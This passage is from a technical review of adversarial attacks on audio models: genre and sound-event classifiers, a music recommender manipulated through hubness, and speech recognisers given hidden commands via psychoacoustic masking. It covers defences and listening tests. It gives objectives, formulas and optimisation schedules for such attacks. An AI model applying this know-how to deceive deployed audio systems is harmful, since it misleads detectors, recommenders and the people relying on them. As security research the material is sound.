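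The two waveform networks also differ. The first layer in Koerich and colleagues' network is a fixed bank of 32 filters that splits the sound into frequency bands, as the inner ear does. The output of that layer is close to a spectrogram, so the network may have had more in common with its substitute than dense-wav had with VGG13.

Koerich and colleagues did not compare their attacks with noise of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the damage depended on the attack's direction. The repeated-step attack must have changed at least 57% of the originally correct labels, compared with 21% for white noise at a similar SNR in the 2019 experiments. The gap is large, but the networks and sounds were different, and Kereliuk and colleagues found that genre networks can be very sensitive to faint high frequencies. A simple control would be to choose the signs in the fast gradient sign method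 by coin toss, rebuild the sound in the same way and count how many labels change.

Four people compared originals with perturbed versions over desktop speakers and noticed a difference in every pair. Most described it as a small background noise that did not affect the genre they heard. The team calls this result disappointing. With only four listeners, the test is weak evidence of how noticeable the noise would be to someone who had no original for comparison.

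### One perturbation for many sounds

An ordinary adversarial example is made for one recording, so it is useless to the burglar in the earlier example. A universal perturbation is a single signal that changes the label of most recordings it is added to, so an attacker can prepare it without knowing the sound in advance.

Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, looked for a signal $v$ that satisfies

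$$\Pr_x\big(f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big)\geq 1-\delta \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert v\rVert_p\leq\xi.$$

The first condition requires the label to change for at least a share $1-\delta$ of recordings, set at 90%. The second limits the size of the signal.

They compared two ways of finding it. The greedy method, which comes from work on images, goes through a set of recordings one at a time. If the current signal already fools the network on a recording, the method moves on. If not, it finds the smallest addition that would, adds it to the signal and trims the total back to the size limit. The penalty method instead improves the signal on a batch of 100 recordings at once, by minimising

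$$20\log_{10}\mathrm{RMS}(v)+c\cdot g(x+v),$$

where RMS is the signal's average amplitude (the root mean square of its samples) and $g$ is the Carlini–Wagner margin, adapted here to accept any wrong label. The second term is large while the correct label still leads, and $c$ sets its weight against the loudness.

They used clips of about three seconds from UrbanSound8K and five networks that take the raw waveform as input. They built each signal from 1,000 training clips and tested it on 874 others. In the table, "own success" is the share of new clips whose label changed on the network the signal was built for. "Transfer" is the average share for the other four networks, calculated from the published figures.

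| Substitute | Greedy, SNR | Greedy, own success | Greedy, transfer | Penalty, SNR | Penalty, own success | Penalty, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D CNN Rand | 25.2 dB | 41% | 26% | 20.4 dB | 88% | 49% |
| 1D CNN Gamma | 22.9 dB | 74% | 44% | 20.6 dB | 86% | 52% |
| ENVnet-V2 | 25.0 dB | 67% | 31% | 18.7 dB | 83% | 47% |
| SincNet | 24.0 dB | 89% | 19% | 30.0 dB | 92% | 15% |
| SincNet+VGG19 | 26.4 dB | 84% | 18% | 23.6 dB | 87% | 24% |

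For all five substitutes, the louder of the two signals transferred better. In four cases it was also more successful on the substitute itself, so loudness may not be the only reason. The exception was SincNet, where the penalty method's signal was half as strong as the greedy method's and worked slightly better on SincNet itself, but transferred slightly less well.

SincNet was the easiest network to fool and the worst substitute for building attacks on other networks. An attack that minimises loudness can stop early on a fragile network, leaving a signal too weak to affect more robust ones. The best substitute may therefore be a network that is hard to fool. Loudness does not fully explain the result, though, because the greedy signal built on SincNet was slightly louder than the one built on ENVnet-V2 but transferred much less.

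Making the other networks choose a particular label was much harder. With the penalty method, between 10% and 25% of the clips received the chosen label. A signal with no effect would give a rate of 10%, because each of the ten classes took a turn as the chosen label and every clip already has one of them. Most of the rates were below 16%, so there was little targeted transfer.

The greedy method's reported rates are far higher, at up to 53%, but its targeted figures may count every changed label. Averaged over all pairs of networks, the method produced the chosen label as often as it produced any wrong label, 27% of the time, although producing a chosen label is much harder.

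Using a single recording, the penalty method found universal perturbations that changed 70% of the labels on 1D CNN Gamma, at an SNR of 18.5 dB. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, also from 2019, reports universal perturbations that disrupt speech transcription and transfer "to a significant extent" between different architectures.

A burglar would still have trouble using these signals to fool a sound detector. Abdoli and colleagues report that the signals do not work well when played through the air, and that listeners could hear the added noise, although they still recognised the original sounds. The experiments also started each signal at the first sample of a clip, but a burglar could not control when the detector starts a new segment.

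### Networks that share pretraining

These transfer experiments date from 2019 to 2022, and all use convolutional networks, in one case with a recurrent layer. Many current classifiers instead start from the same few pretrained networks, often transformers, so they could share many weaknesses. An attacker could download the pretrained network and use it as a substitute that already resembles the target classifier.

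Kelly and Chockler found that pretrained genre networks seldom accepted one another's stripped-down recordings, which is some indirect evidence against easy transfer. If networks rely on such different details, a small perturbation aimed at the details one network uses may well miss those another uses. But those recordings are not adversarial examples, so the finding gives a reason to expect weak transfer without measuring it.

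### Querying the victim directly

If the victim reveals its confidence in each label, an attacker can do without a substitute. SirenAttack, described by Du, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *SirenAttack*, repeatedly submits altered versions of a recording and uses the returned scores to decide what to try next. It relies on particle swarm optimisation, the same kind of search that Alexandropoulos later used. Each candidate perturbation receives the score

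$$\max\Big(\max_{j\neq k}p_j(x+r)-p_k(x+r),\;0\Big),$$

where $p_j$ is the victim's confidence in label $j$ and $k$ is the label that the attacker wants. The score falls to zero once label $k$ has caught up with every other label. This is the Carlini–Wagner margin with output probabilities in place of the network's raw scores, which an outsider cannot obtain.

Du and colleagues tried to make classifiers mistake threatening sounds for harmless ones, such as a gunshot for a dog bark. Across three classifiers and three datasets, 80% to 93% of attempts succeeded, at average SNRs of 13 to 22 dB. On GTZAN, the attack produced the chosen genre 89% of the time on a convolutional network, at 15 dB, and 91% of the time on one with recurrent layers, at 17 dB. The best targeted transfer rate in the 2020 study was 31%, although its perturbations were much quieter.

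Searching for an adversarial example by querying the target model takes many queries. Du and colleagues report only the search time, which averaged between four and a half and ten minutes per sound-event recording. Their published settings allow up to 300 rounds of 30 steps with 25 candidates each, or 225,000 queries for one recording. Most searches probably ended well before that, but a commercial service could notice or charge for even a small fraction of this number. A transferred example needs no queries before the final attempt.

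The high success rates may also be partly due to the models attacked. Two of the three sound-event classifiers were logistic models, which are essentially linear and therefore easy to attack. The reported accuracies are also hard to interpret. One is 99.95% on ESC-50, but the test set would have contained only 200 recordings, so a single mistake would lower the accuracy to 99.5%. In 2025, Alexandropoulos found much lower success rates at similar SNRs, and these are a better guide to current networks.

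Du and colleagues also ran one of the larger listening tests in this field, with 200 native English speakers who each heard 20 original and 20 altered one-word commands. They correctly identified the word in 93.5% of the originals and 92% of the altered versions, and nobody heard the attack's target word. But 38.5% of the participants described the altered clips as a little noisy, and another 10.5% described them as noisy. Du and colleagues consider the attack stealthy because few participants attributed the noise to the recording itself rather than to a device such as a loudspeaker. About half of the participants could apparently hear a change, though, so the attack seems less stealthy by that stricter standard.

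Du and colleagues wanted to fool six speech recognition systems that return a transcript without any scores, so they could not develop their attack by querying these systems and relied on transfer instead. They built 500 altered commands using their own network and submitted them to all six. The share transcribed as the chosen word was 10% for Google's service, between 12.8% and 21.2% for four others, and 39.6% for Sphinx. Some of the listed successes turned "go" into "no" or "off" into "on", which a recogniser might do with any noisy recording of a short word. The team reports no comparison with unaltered commands or with plain noise at the same level, so the share of these errors caused by the attack itself is unknown.

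## An instrument classifier and a music recommender attacked through the raw waveform

A musician who uploads a song to a recommendation site controls the file the recommender analyses, and might alter it to gain listeners. In *On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval*, Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021) found that a quiet perturbation could make one such system recommend an obscure song far more often. To choose their method, they first compared four white-box attacks on an instrument classifier, all of which change the audio samples directly.

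### How the gradient reaches the waveform

The classifier takes log-mel spectrograms as input. Prinz and colleagues computed these in a differentiable module in front of the network, so they could backpropagate from the loss $J$ to the audio samples.

The least obvious step is the last one, from the spectrogram to the samples. Let $F[m,u]$ again be the Fourier value for frequency band $m$ in window $u$, with phase $\varphi[m,u]$ and energy $P[m,u]=|F[m,u]|^2$. The gradient for sample $x[n]$ is

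$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x[n]}=\sum_{u,m}\frac{\partial J}{\partial P[m,u]}\cdot 2\,w[n-uH]\,|F[m,u]|\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi m(n-uH)}{L}+\varphi[m,u]\Big).$$

The sum covers every window that contains the sample. This classifier uses windows of 2,048 samples with a step of 512, so each sample falls in four windows. The cosine is the tone the recording already contains at that frequency, in the same phase. To raise the loss, an attacker adds a little of that tone if more energy in the cell would increase the loss, and removes a little if it would decrease the loss.

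The waveform attack changes the audio samples directly, so it doesn't need the Griffin–Lim repairs in Kereliuk and colleagues' genre attack, which edited the spectrogram. The software computes each spectrogram from the altered samples, so its overlapping windows are always consistent. The attacker can also limit the size of the perturbation in the waveform itself.

### Four attacks on the instrument classifier

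The team used 799 recordings of single notes, solo instruments and singing, with 12 labels. They trained a convolutional network on 599 recordings and attacked it on the other 200. Before the attacks, its accuracy on those 200 was 83.5%, compared with 12.5% for always answering "gong". They had also used the 200 recordings to tune the network, but repeating the experiment with a separate test set gave very similar results.

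Two of the attacks are untargeted: the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps from a random starting point. The other two are targeted and adapt the attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for speech recognition in 2018. The simpler one minimises

$$\lVert r\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,J(x+r,k),$$

where $k$ is a wrong label, here picked at random for each recording, and $J$ is the ordinary training loss for that label. This replaces the margin between class scores in their image attack. The multi-scale version replaces the first term with the difference between the spectrograms of the original and altered recordings, computed with six window lengths from 64 to 2,048 samples.

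For each attack, Prinz and colleagues searched for the settings with the highest average SNR that still changed at least 150 of the 200 labels, then repeated the search with a minimum of 180.

| Attack | Accuracy, at least 150 changed | SNR | Accuracy, at least 180 changed | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 25.0% | −7.7 dB | 13.0% (179 changed) | −24.8 dB |
| PGD | 17.1% | 40.1 dB | 2.6% | 16.5 dB |
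| Carlini–Wagner (speech version) | 20.1% | 44.2 dB | 9.4% | 43.0 dB |
| Multi-scale Carlini–Wagner | 16.7% | 43.8 dB | 2.4% | 39.5 dB |

The fast gradient sign method failed in practice, as it had on sound-event classifiers. Its perturbations had 2.4 times the recordings' amplitude in one case and 17 times in the other. PGD worked well until the team required 180 changes. Its objective doesn't favour small perturbations, so only a cap on each sample limits the perturbation's size. The settings that met the higher requirement typically succeeded after two steps, so a finer search might have found quieter examples. The targeted attacks have a harder task, but they penalise size directly and produced smaller perturbations.

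The study also includes a noise control, which the transfer experiments lack. White noise at 42.7 dB lowered accuracy only to 78.5%, while the Carlini–Wagner attack lowered it to 20.1% with a slightly weaker perturbation. The direction of the perturbation must therefore account for nearly all of the drop in accuracy. The team also tried to make the network label recordings as accordion, one of the hardest labels to produce. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 184 of 188 recordings, at an average of 37.4 dB.

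The evidence that people can hardly hear these changes is weaker. It consists of the SNRs and some recordings published with the article, with no test on independent listeners. Solo instruments are at least a demanding choice, since they contain little other sound to mask a perturbation. Prinz and colleagues write that at around 40 dB the perturbations are usually either hard to notice or audible as faint high-frequency noise. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025), a later paper from the same group, describes the 40 dB examples from 2021 as "moderately perceptible".

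### Songs that resemble too many others

The recommender came from FM4 Soundpark, an Austrian site where little-known musicians upload songs that anyone can play and download for free. Prinz and colleagues took 15,750 songs from the site.

To compare songs, the recommender takes the middle two minutes of each and computes 20 MFCCs for every short window. It then summarises them with a Gaussian distribution, which records the average of each coefficient and how the coefficients vary together. The distribution models timbre. Shuffling the windows would not change it, so melody and rhythm have little effect on the comparison.

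The distance between songs $x$ and $t$, with Gaussians $G_x$ and $G_t$, is

$$D(x,t)=\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(G_x\Vert G_t)+\mathrm{KL}(G_t\Vert G_x)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. If there is only one coefficient, with the same spread $\sigma$ in both songs and averages that differ by $\Delta$, the distance is $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$. A difference of 2 gives a distance of 2 if the spread is 1, but 0.125 if the spread is 4. For each song, the site recommends the five other songs at the smallest distance.

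In spaces with many dimensions, some points lie closer to the centre of the data and are therefore closer, on average, to all other points. Songs at such points, called hubs, appear in the recommendation lists of many other songs. Each list has five places, so songs appear in five lists on average. On Soundpark, 644 songs appeared in more than 25 lists, and 5,631 songs, over a third of the catalogue, appeared in none.

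The attack moves an obscure song towards the nearest hub $t$ by minimising

$$\lVert r\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,D(x+r,t).$$

The gradient now passes back through the Gaussian and the MFCCs as well as the spectrogram. As the song's timbre model approaches the hub's, its distances to all other songs also approach the hub's, so it enters many of the same lists. The search stops when the song appears in enough lists to count as a hub, or after 500 steps. Prinz and colleagues repeated the attack with five definitions of a hub.

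| Lists a hub must exceed | Hubs before the attack | Songs turned into hubs | Average SNR | Average number of lists afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 644 | 6,381 (40.5%) | 39.1 dB | 48.5 |
| 50 | 203 | 4,313 (27.4%) | 38.8 dB | 85.3 |
| 75 | 83 | 3,080 (19.6%) | 38.8 dB | 119.6 |
| 100 | 32 | 2,357 (15.0%) | 38.7 dB | 153.1 |
| 125 | 14 | 2,244 (14.2%) | 38.5 dB | 183.0 |

Songs that did not become hubs often still appeared in more recommendation lists after the attack. With the threshold at 25, about 92% of the songs that had been in no list before the attack appeared in at least one afterward.

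The article's abstract mentions boosting playcounts, but the experiment measured how many recommendation lists a song appeared in. A song in 48.5 lists would be recommended for about 0.3% of starting songs, compared with 0.03% for an average song. That is nearly a tenfold gain, but the exposure is still modest, and nobody measured how many listeners would click.

The 40.5% figure also applies only to one altered song at a time, because the team tested each one against an otherwise clean catalogue. If all 6,381 songs had averaged 48.5 places at once, they would have filled about 309,000 places, but the catalogue's lists have only 78,750. If musicians all used the attack, their gains would largely cancel out.

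### Whether this is a security problem

In their 2020 preprint, *End-to-end adversarial white box attacks on music instrument classification*, Prinz and Flexer wrote that adversarial attacks typically pose no security threat in music retrieval. The 2021 article revises this view. If a service pays musicians by the number of plays, a song that becomes a hub could gain an unfair share of the revenue, and it displaces another song from every list it enters.

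This is a good reply to the claim that nobody has a motive. Whether an attacker has the means depends on the service, because the attack needs the algorithm, the whole catalogue and a way to upload songs. Soundpark met all three conditions, since researchers had published its method and the music was free to download. But because the music was free, there was little money to gain. A commercial service offers more to gain but reveals much less. Prinz and colleagues suggest that an attacker could query such a service to find songs that it recommends often, then alter a new song to bring it closer to them, but they did not test this.

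Many services also base recommendations on what people with similar habits listen to, which a change to the audio cannot directly affect. New songs are an exception because nobody has listened to them yet. *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation* (2026) compares several current methods that represent a new track by its audio, sometimes with information about the artist. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) argues that content is the more immediate target when an item has no listening or viewing history to manipulate. Its attacks alter images and text, however, so the risk to a modern audio-based recommender is plausible but has less direct evidence.

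### A defence that makes similarity mutual

A hub's relationships are lopsided. It's among the nearest neighbours of a great many songs, but most of these are not among its own. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2022), in *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks*, used this to defend the Soundpark recommender. They replaced the distance with one based on Mutual Proximity, an existing method for reducing hubness. In a catalogue of $n$ songs, it is the share of songs $j$ that are farther from $x$ than $t$ is, and also farther from $t$ than $x$ is:

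$$\mathrm{MP}(x,t)=\frac{\big|\{j:D(x,j)>D(x,t)\}\cap\{j:D(t,j)>D(t,x)\}\big|}{n}.$$

The new distance is $1-\mathrm{MP}$. In a catalogue of 1,000 songs, a hub might be the nearest neighbour of an obscure song even though 600 other songs are closer to the hub than the obscure song is. Fewer than 400 songs can then meet both conditions, so the new distance between the hub and the obscure song is more than 0.6. If two songs in the same catalogue are each among the other's ten nearest, the new distance between them is at most 0.02.

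On a sample of 5,000 Soundpark songs, the change reduced the number of hubs from 202 to 3 and the number of songs that appeared in no list from 1,663 to 408. A measure of retrieval accuracy rose slightly, from 43.7% to 47.7%, so the defence seems to improve the recommender even when it isn't under attack.

Hoedt and colleagues then attacked the defended system with full knowledge of the defence. In one attack, they kept the old objective but continued until the song became a hub under the new distance. In another, they tried to reduce an approximation of the new distance, with and without a penalty on the perturbation's size.

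| System and attack | Songs turned into hubs | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, original attack | 44.1% | 39.0 dB |
| Defended, old objective | 2.5% | 28.3 dB |
| Defended, new distance | 0.4% | 42.9 dB |
| Defended, new distance, no size penalty | 5.7% | 20.4 dB |

The drop is large, and the two more successful attacks on the defended system also needed much louder perturbations. But the 0.4% success rate is probably due partly to a weak attack. Mutual Proximity counts songs, so it changes in jumps and has no usable gradient. The attack therefore smooths each comparison with a tanh function, whose slope falls to 1% of its maximum once two distances differ by 3. If typical differences are larger than that, the gradient gives the search almost no guidance. The attack with the cruder objective did better despite using less knowledge of the defence, which also suggests that the smoothed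 objective was hard to optimise. A better approximation might raise the success rate.

The definition of success also excludes smaller gains. A song that rises from no recommendation lists to 20 counts as a failure, although it then appears four times as often as the average song. The defence addresses only attacks that exploit hubs. It should do little against a musician who makes a song resemble one particular popular song, because that similarity would be mutual.

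Mutual Proximity can also repair recommendations after an attack. It removed hub status from 99.4% of the 2,206 songs that had become hubs in the undefended system, but the perturbations in those songs were not designed to withstand it.

### Newer attacks on music systems

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a genre classifier and a program that recognises cover versions in *MAIA*. Their method finds the passages that most affect the model's output, cuts them out and fills the gaps using a generative network, rather than adding noise throughout. In the white-box version, gradients guide the replacement towards one that produces a wrong answer. The black-box version finds the passages by silencing short sections in turn, then tries different replacements. Its limit was 1,000 queries, far fewer than SirenAttack's settings allowed.

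The reported success rates on genre, 93.5% for the white-box attack and 77.9% for the black-box attack, do not fit the accuracy figures. If the classifier had mislabelled 93.5% of the test recordings, its accuracy could be no higher than 6.5%. Liu and colleagues report a fall from 82.8% to 46.6%, a loss of about 44% of the correct answers. The same calculation for the black-box attack gives 27%. These lower figures are the safer estimates until someone explains the difference.

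Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026) tested instrument recognition by the pretrained networks PaSST and CNN14 in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, using NSynth, a collection of about 306,000 notes. Their attack acts like an equaliser, raising or lowering each mel band by a constant factor for the whole recording. It changes the spectrogram and is far more restricted than a waveform attack, with only 128 adjustable numbers for PaSST and 64 for CNN14. Accuracy still fell substantially on both networks. On CNN14, however, filters found by gradient search were not significantly more effective than random ones, so that network's weakness on instruments may be a general sensitivity to changes in tone colour.

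In a 2025 study, Hoedt and colleagues compared networks that rate the emotions in film music. One version first estimates seven properties that people can understand, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and calculates the emotions from these. At SNRs of roughly 32 to 37 dB, the attack distorted its ratings much less than those of two ordinary networks, and about as little as those of networks trained on adversarial examples. They attribute this to the interpretable design, and rule out the extra layer as the cause because one of the ordinary networks had it too. But the interpretable network was also trained on 5,000 rated excerpts, while the ordinary ones were trained only on the 360 film excerpts, so the additional data could account for some of its robustness.

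## Keeping the change below what listeners hear

Most of the attacks so far limit a perturbation's total energy or its largest sample, but how easily people hear it also depends on where that energy falls. In 2018 and 2019, two teams attacking speech recognisers accounted for this when searching for a perturbation. Both also ran proper listening tests, which are rare in work on music and everyday sounds.

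### How a loud sound hides a quiet one

In frequency masking, a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 encoders estimate the masking threshold, the level at each frequency below which a listener should hear nothing, and save space by discarding detail under it. An attacker can use the same estimate to decide where to put a perturbation.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a full recipe. Their software computes a threshold for each window of 2,048 samples, with a step of 512. It converts the window's spectrum to decibels and shifts it so that the loudest frequency sits at 96 dB. It then looks for maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum that a person could hear in silence and that are the strongest within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing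 into 24 bands that match the ear's ability to separate pitches. A frequency of $f$ hertz lies at

$$b(f)=13\arctan\frac{0.76f}{1000}+3.5\arctan\Big(\frac{f}{7500}\Big)^2.$$

A masker of level $L$ at position $b_m$ hides sounds at position $b$ up to the level

$$T(b)=L-6.025-0.275\,b_m+\begin{cases}27\,(b-b_m) & b\le b_m\\ -\big(27-0.37\max(L-40,0)\big)(b-b_m) & b>b_m.\end{cases}$$

The threshold drops by 27 dB per Bark below the masker's pitch and more gradually above it, especially for louder maskers. The final threshold $\theta$ is the sum of the energies of the individual thresholds and the threshold in quiet, which is the faintest level a person can hear at that frequency in silence.

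Suppose a window contains only a 96 dB tone at 1 kHz (8.5 Bark). The numbers in this example are illustrative, calculated from these formulas without a minor smoothing step. The tone hides anything below 87.6 dB at its own pitch, and this threshold falls by about 6.3 dB per Bark above that pitch. An attacker adds a 60 dB perturbation at one of four frequencies.

| Frequency of the perturbation | Masking threshold | Perturbation of 60 dB |
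|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 6 dB | 54 dB above the threshold |
| 1.1 kHz | 84 dB | 24 dB below the threshold |
| 2 kHz | 59 dB | 1 dB above the threshold |
| 4 kHz | 33 dB | 27 dB above the threshold |

Each perturbation has the same energy, so the SNR is 36 dB in every row. Yet a listener should not notice the perturbation at 1.1 kHz and should hear the one at 4 kHz as a clear extra tone.

The formulas also imply that turning the volume down can make a hidden perturbation audible. Suppose the perturbation at 2 kHz has a level of 55 dB, just under the threshold, and the listener lowers the volume by 36 dB. The tone is now at 60 dB and the perturbation at 19 dB. At this lower level, the tone's masking falls by almost 20 dB per Bark and no longer reaches 2 kHz. A person in a silent room can hear sounds of about 0 dB at that frequency, so the perturbation is audible.

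### A hidden sentence in speech, music and birdsong

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues took their thresholds from the MP3 model. They attacked Kaldi, a widely used open-source speech recogniser, with full knowledge of its weights. They wanted it to transcribe a recording as a sentence of their choice.

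Their method changes the gradient instead of the loss. Let $H$ be the threshold for each time and frequency, $D$ the perturbation's current level there, and $\lambda$ the number of decibels by which the perturbation may exceed the threshold. The remaining room is $H-D+\lambda$, with negative values set to zero. The software rescales this room to between 0 and 1, then multiplies the gradient by it and by a rescaled copy of $H$. Each step therefore changes the recording most where there is plenty of room and hardly at all where there is none.

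They also used forced alignment, which matches the sounds of the hidden sentence to the parts of the recording that suit them best. With an allowance of 20 dB, alignment lowered Kaldi's word error rate on the hidden sentence from 64% to 36% and also made the perturbation less audible by their measure.

The table shows results for 72 speech clips and 70 music clips after 500 steps. A high word error rate means the attack failed, and the rate can exceed 100% because the recogniser may insert extra words. "Excess" is the average amount by which the perturbation exceeds the threshold, counting times and frequencies where it stays below as zero. The SNRs cover only successful examples.

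| Allowance | Word error rate, speech | Excess, speech | Excess, music | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold used | 2% | 10.1 dB | 4.9 dB | 15.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11% | 6.5 dB | 3.6 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36% | 5.5 dB | 3.4 dB | 21.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 138% | 3.1 dB | 2.0 dB | 19.4 dB |

The paper's formula for excess has the opposite sign and would measure unused room below the threshold, but the reported numbers make sense only as excess. A stricter threshold made the perturbation less audible and the attack harder. A longer search helped, and with up to 5,000 steps and randomly paired clips and sentences, 91 to 98 of 100 attempts produced the hidden sentence without an error. The excess was much lower in music than in speech, probably because music fills more of the spectrum and masks more. Tightening the allowance from 20 to 0 dB lowered both the excess and the SNR, so the two measures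 rank the settings differently.

Schönherr and colleagues tested the altered audio on people wearing headphones in a soundproofed room. In one test, 22 listeners typed out what they heard in 21 clips, some original and some altered. Their word error rate was 12.6% on both kinds. The only words they recognised from the hidden sentences were short ones such as "is" and "the", which were also in the originals. Three of the clips contained only the perturbation, and nobody heard any speech in those.

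In the other test, 30 people rated the sound quality of several versions of a clip from 0 to 100, with the unaltered clip hidden among them. The team excluded ratings from three people who failed the standard checks. Versions made with the thresholds scored significantly higher than versions made without them, but listeners still usually rated the original higher. The altered versions often scored about as well as the original for only one of the nine clips, a recording of birdsong.

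The listening tests used only examples that had succeeded within 500 steps. At an allowance of 0 dB, most attempts had probably failed by then, so the listeners heard the easier cases. Even so, the tests show that people can still understand the altered speech and that a careful listener can usually hear the change.

### Fooling the model first, then hiding the change

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser, and put the threshold into the loss:

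$$\mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,k)+\alpha\,\ell_\theta(x,r),\qquad \ell_\theta=\frac{1}{N/2+1}\sum_{m=0}^{N/2}\max\big(p_r[m]-\theta[m],\,0\big).$$

Here $k$ is the chosen sentence, $N=2048$ is the window length, and $p_r[m]$ is the level of the perturbation in frequency band $m$, on the same scale as the threshold. The second term is a hinge that penalises only the amount by which the perturbation exceeds the threshold. In the illustrative window, the perturbation at 1.1 kHz would add nothing to the sum, and the one at 4 kHz would add 27. The actual program compares energies instead of decibels because the logarithm made the optimisation unstable.

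Minimising both terms from the start worked poorly, since the search had to fool the network and push a large perturbation under the threshold at the same time. The team therefore split the attack into two stages:

- For 1,000 steps, $\alpha$ is zero and the search only tries to fool the network. A cap limits the change to each sample, and the software tightens it by a fifth or more each time a check finds that the attack works.
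- For another 4,000 steps, there is no cap, and $\alpha$ starts at 0.05. Every 20 steps, if the network still outputs the chosen sentence, the software multiplies $\alpha$ by 1.2 to press harder on audibility. Every 50 steps, if the attack has stopped working, it multiplies $\alpha$ by 0.8.

Removing the cap lets the perturbation grow where the speech masks it. But exceeding the threshold only adds a penalty, so some of the perturbation may remain above it.

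The attack succeeded on all 1,000 recordings, each with a different target sentence of similar length. Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed simple control questions, and assigned each of the others one of three listening tasks to do with headphones. For comparison, they included the 2018 speech attack by Carlini and Wagner, which limits only the largest change to any sample.

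| Task | Control | 2018 attack | Attack with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear one clip: does it contain any noise? | 19% yes for originals | 66% yes | 23% yes |
| Hear the original and the altered clip: which sounds more natural? | 50% expected from guessing | 82% chose the original | 66% chose the original |
| Hear two clips: are they identical? | 85% yes for the same clip twice | 24% yes | 76% yes |

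Masking made a large difference in every task. The difference between 23% and 19% is not statistically significant, so people who heard a single clip had no clear reason to suspect it. But a score of 66% in the paired task means some listeners could hear the change. If people guessed whenever they couldn't hear the difference, they heard it in about a third of the comparisons. The paper calls the examples "effectively imperceptible", which is too strong for listeners who can compare them with the original.

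Hiding the perturbation became much harder when the attack also had to work when played in a room. The examples above failed completely in simulated rooms. A version optimised for many simulated rooms and for masking succeeded about half the time, but 83% of answers reported noise in it, compared with 6% for the originals. In the earlier test, 19% of answers had reported noise in originals. Qin and colleagues think the obviously noisy clips in the later test made clean ones easier to recognise, so these percentages may depend on which other clips listeners hear.

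In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) later combined the stages, using both the masking model and simulated rooms from the start of the search.

Unlike these attacks, which had to produce a whole sentence, an attack on a music or sound-event classifier needs only one wrong label, so it should require less energy. Music also masks added sound better than speech does. But log-mel classifiers are especially sensitive to changes in quiet passages, where masking hides the least. An attacker who keeps the change below the masking threshold may therefore have to avoid the passages where these classifiers are easiest to fool.

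### A common distortion limit and what people heard

Many papers use a decibel limit instead of a listening test. In their speech paper, *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner compare the loudness of the perturbation with that of the recording. They acknowledge that this measure may be imperfect but assume that a small enough perturbation will be imperceptible. Later speech researchers accepted perturbations whose loudest sample was at least 32 dB quieter than the loudest sample of the recording.

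Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested this convention on a network that recognises one-second spoken commands. They first used DeepFool to make perturbations for individual recordings, and judged them "undoubtedly imperceptible" when they listened themselves. They therefore switched to universal perturbations, which are louder, and made five for each command, each meant to work on any recording of that word.

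By the usual measure, these perturbations were very quiet, averaging at least 40 dB below the recording for every spoken command. About 90% or more of the clips met the 32 dB limit. But a one-second command contains pauses before and after the word. Vadillo and Santana separated the stretch that holds 95% of the energy from the rest, which they treated as background. When they compared average levels in the background alone, most clips did not meet the limit, and in about half of them the perturbation was less than 20 dB quieter than the recording.

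They then asked 18 people to judge the clips in two ways. Each person first heard 12 clips, some original and some altered, named the command in each, and rated how natural it sounded from 1 (clearly artificial noise) to 5 (no artificial noise). The listeners almost always recognised the command, with only 4 mistakes on altered clips and 9 on originals. But they gave a score of 4 or 5 to 65.5% of the originals and only 33% of the altered clips.

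In the second part, an ABX test, listeners heard an original and an altered clip, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Listeners were right 97.2% of the time for quiet recordings, 91.7% for medium ones and 55.6% for loud ones.

Vadillo and Santana conclude that the perturbations are undetectable in loud recordings, but their data are too limited to establish this. Six people made 36 choices at each loudness level, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct choices in loud recordings runs from 38% to 72%. At the upper end, listeners would have heard the difference in over 40% of trials and guessed in the rest.

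The evidence against the 32 dB limit is also incomplete, because the paper does not give the measurements for the clips that people heard. A universal perturbation has the same strength in every clip, so it is relatively louder in quiet clips, and these may be the ones that missed the limit. The results for the medium clips are harder to explain this way, because so few clips in the whole collection missed the limit. On their demonstration page, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Command Classification*, Vadillo and Santana also provide an example that scores 40 dB by the usual measure but only 19 dB in the background. They describe such perturbations as easily detectable.

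*Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (University of the Basque Country, 2021) reports that the later journal version of the study had 36 participants and reached the same conclusion about the usual measures. Vadillo adds there that different kinds of audio will probably need different measures. A limit tuned to speech with pauses may be too strict for dense music and too lenient for a single drum hit.

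### Four claims behind the word "imperceptible"

Papers on audio attacks use "imperceptible" for several claims, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | Test that can support it |
|---|---|
| The change is inaudible | Listeners compare the altered clip with the original and do no better than guessing over many trials |
| The change is audible but goes unnoticed | Listeners who don't expect an attack hear the clip alone and find it no odder than an original |
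| Listeners notice the change, but it is harmless | They still identify the word, genre or sound correctly and do not hear the attacker's label |
| The change scores well on a metric | Software computes the score, which is evidence about hearing only if it predicts people's ratings of similar changes |

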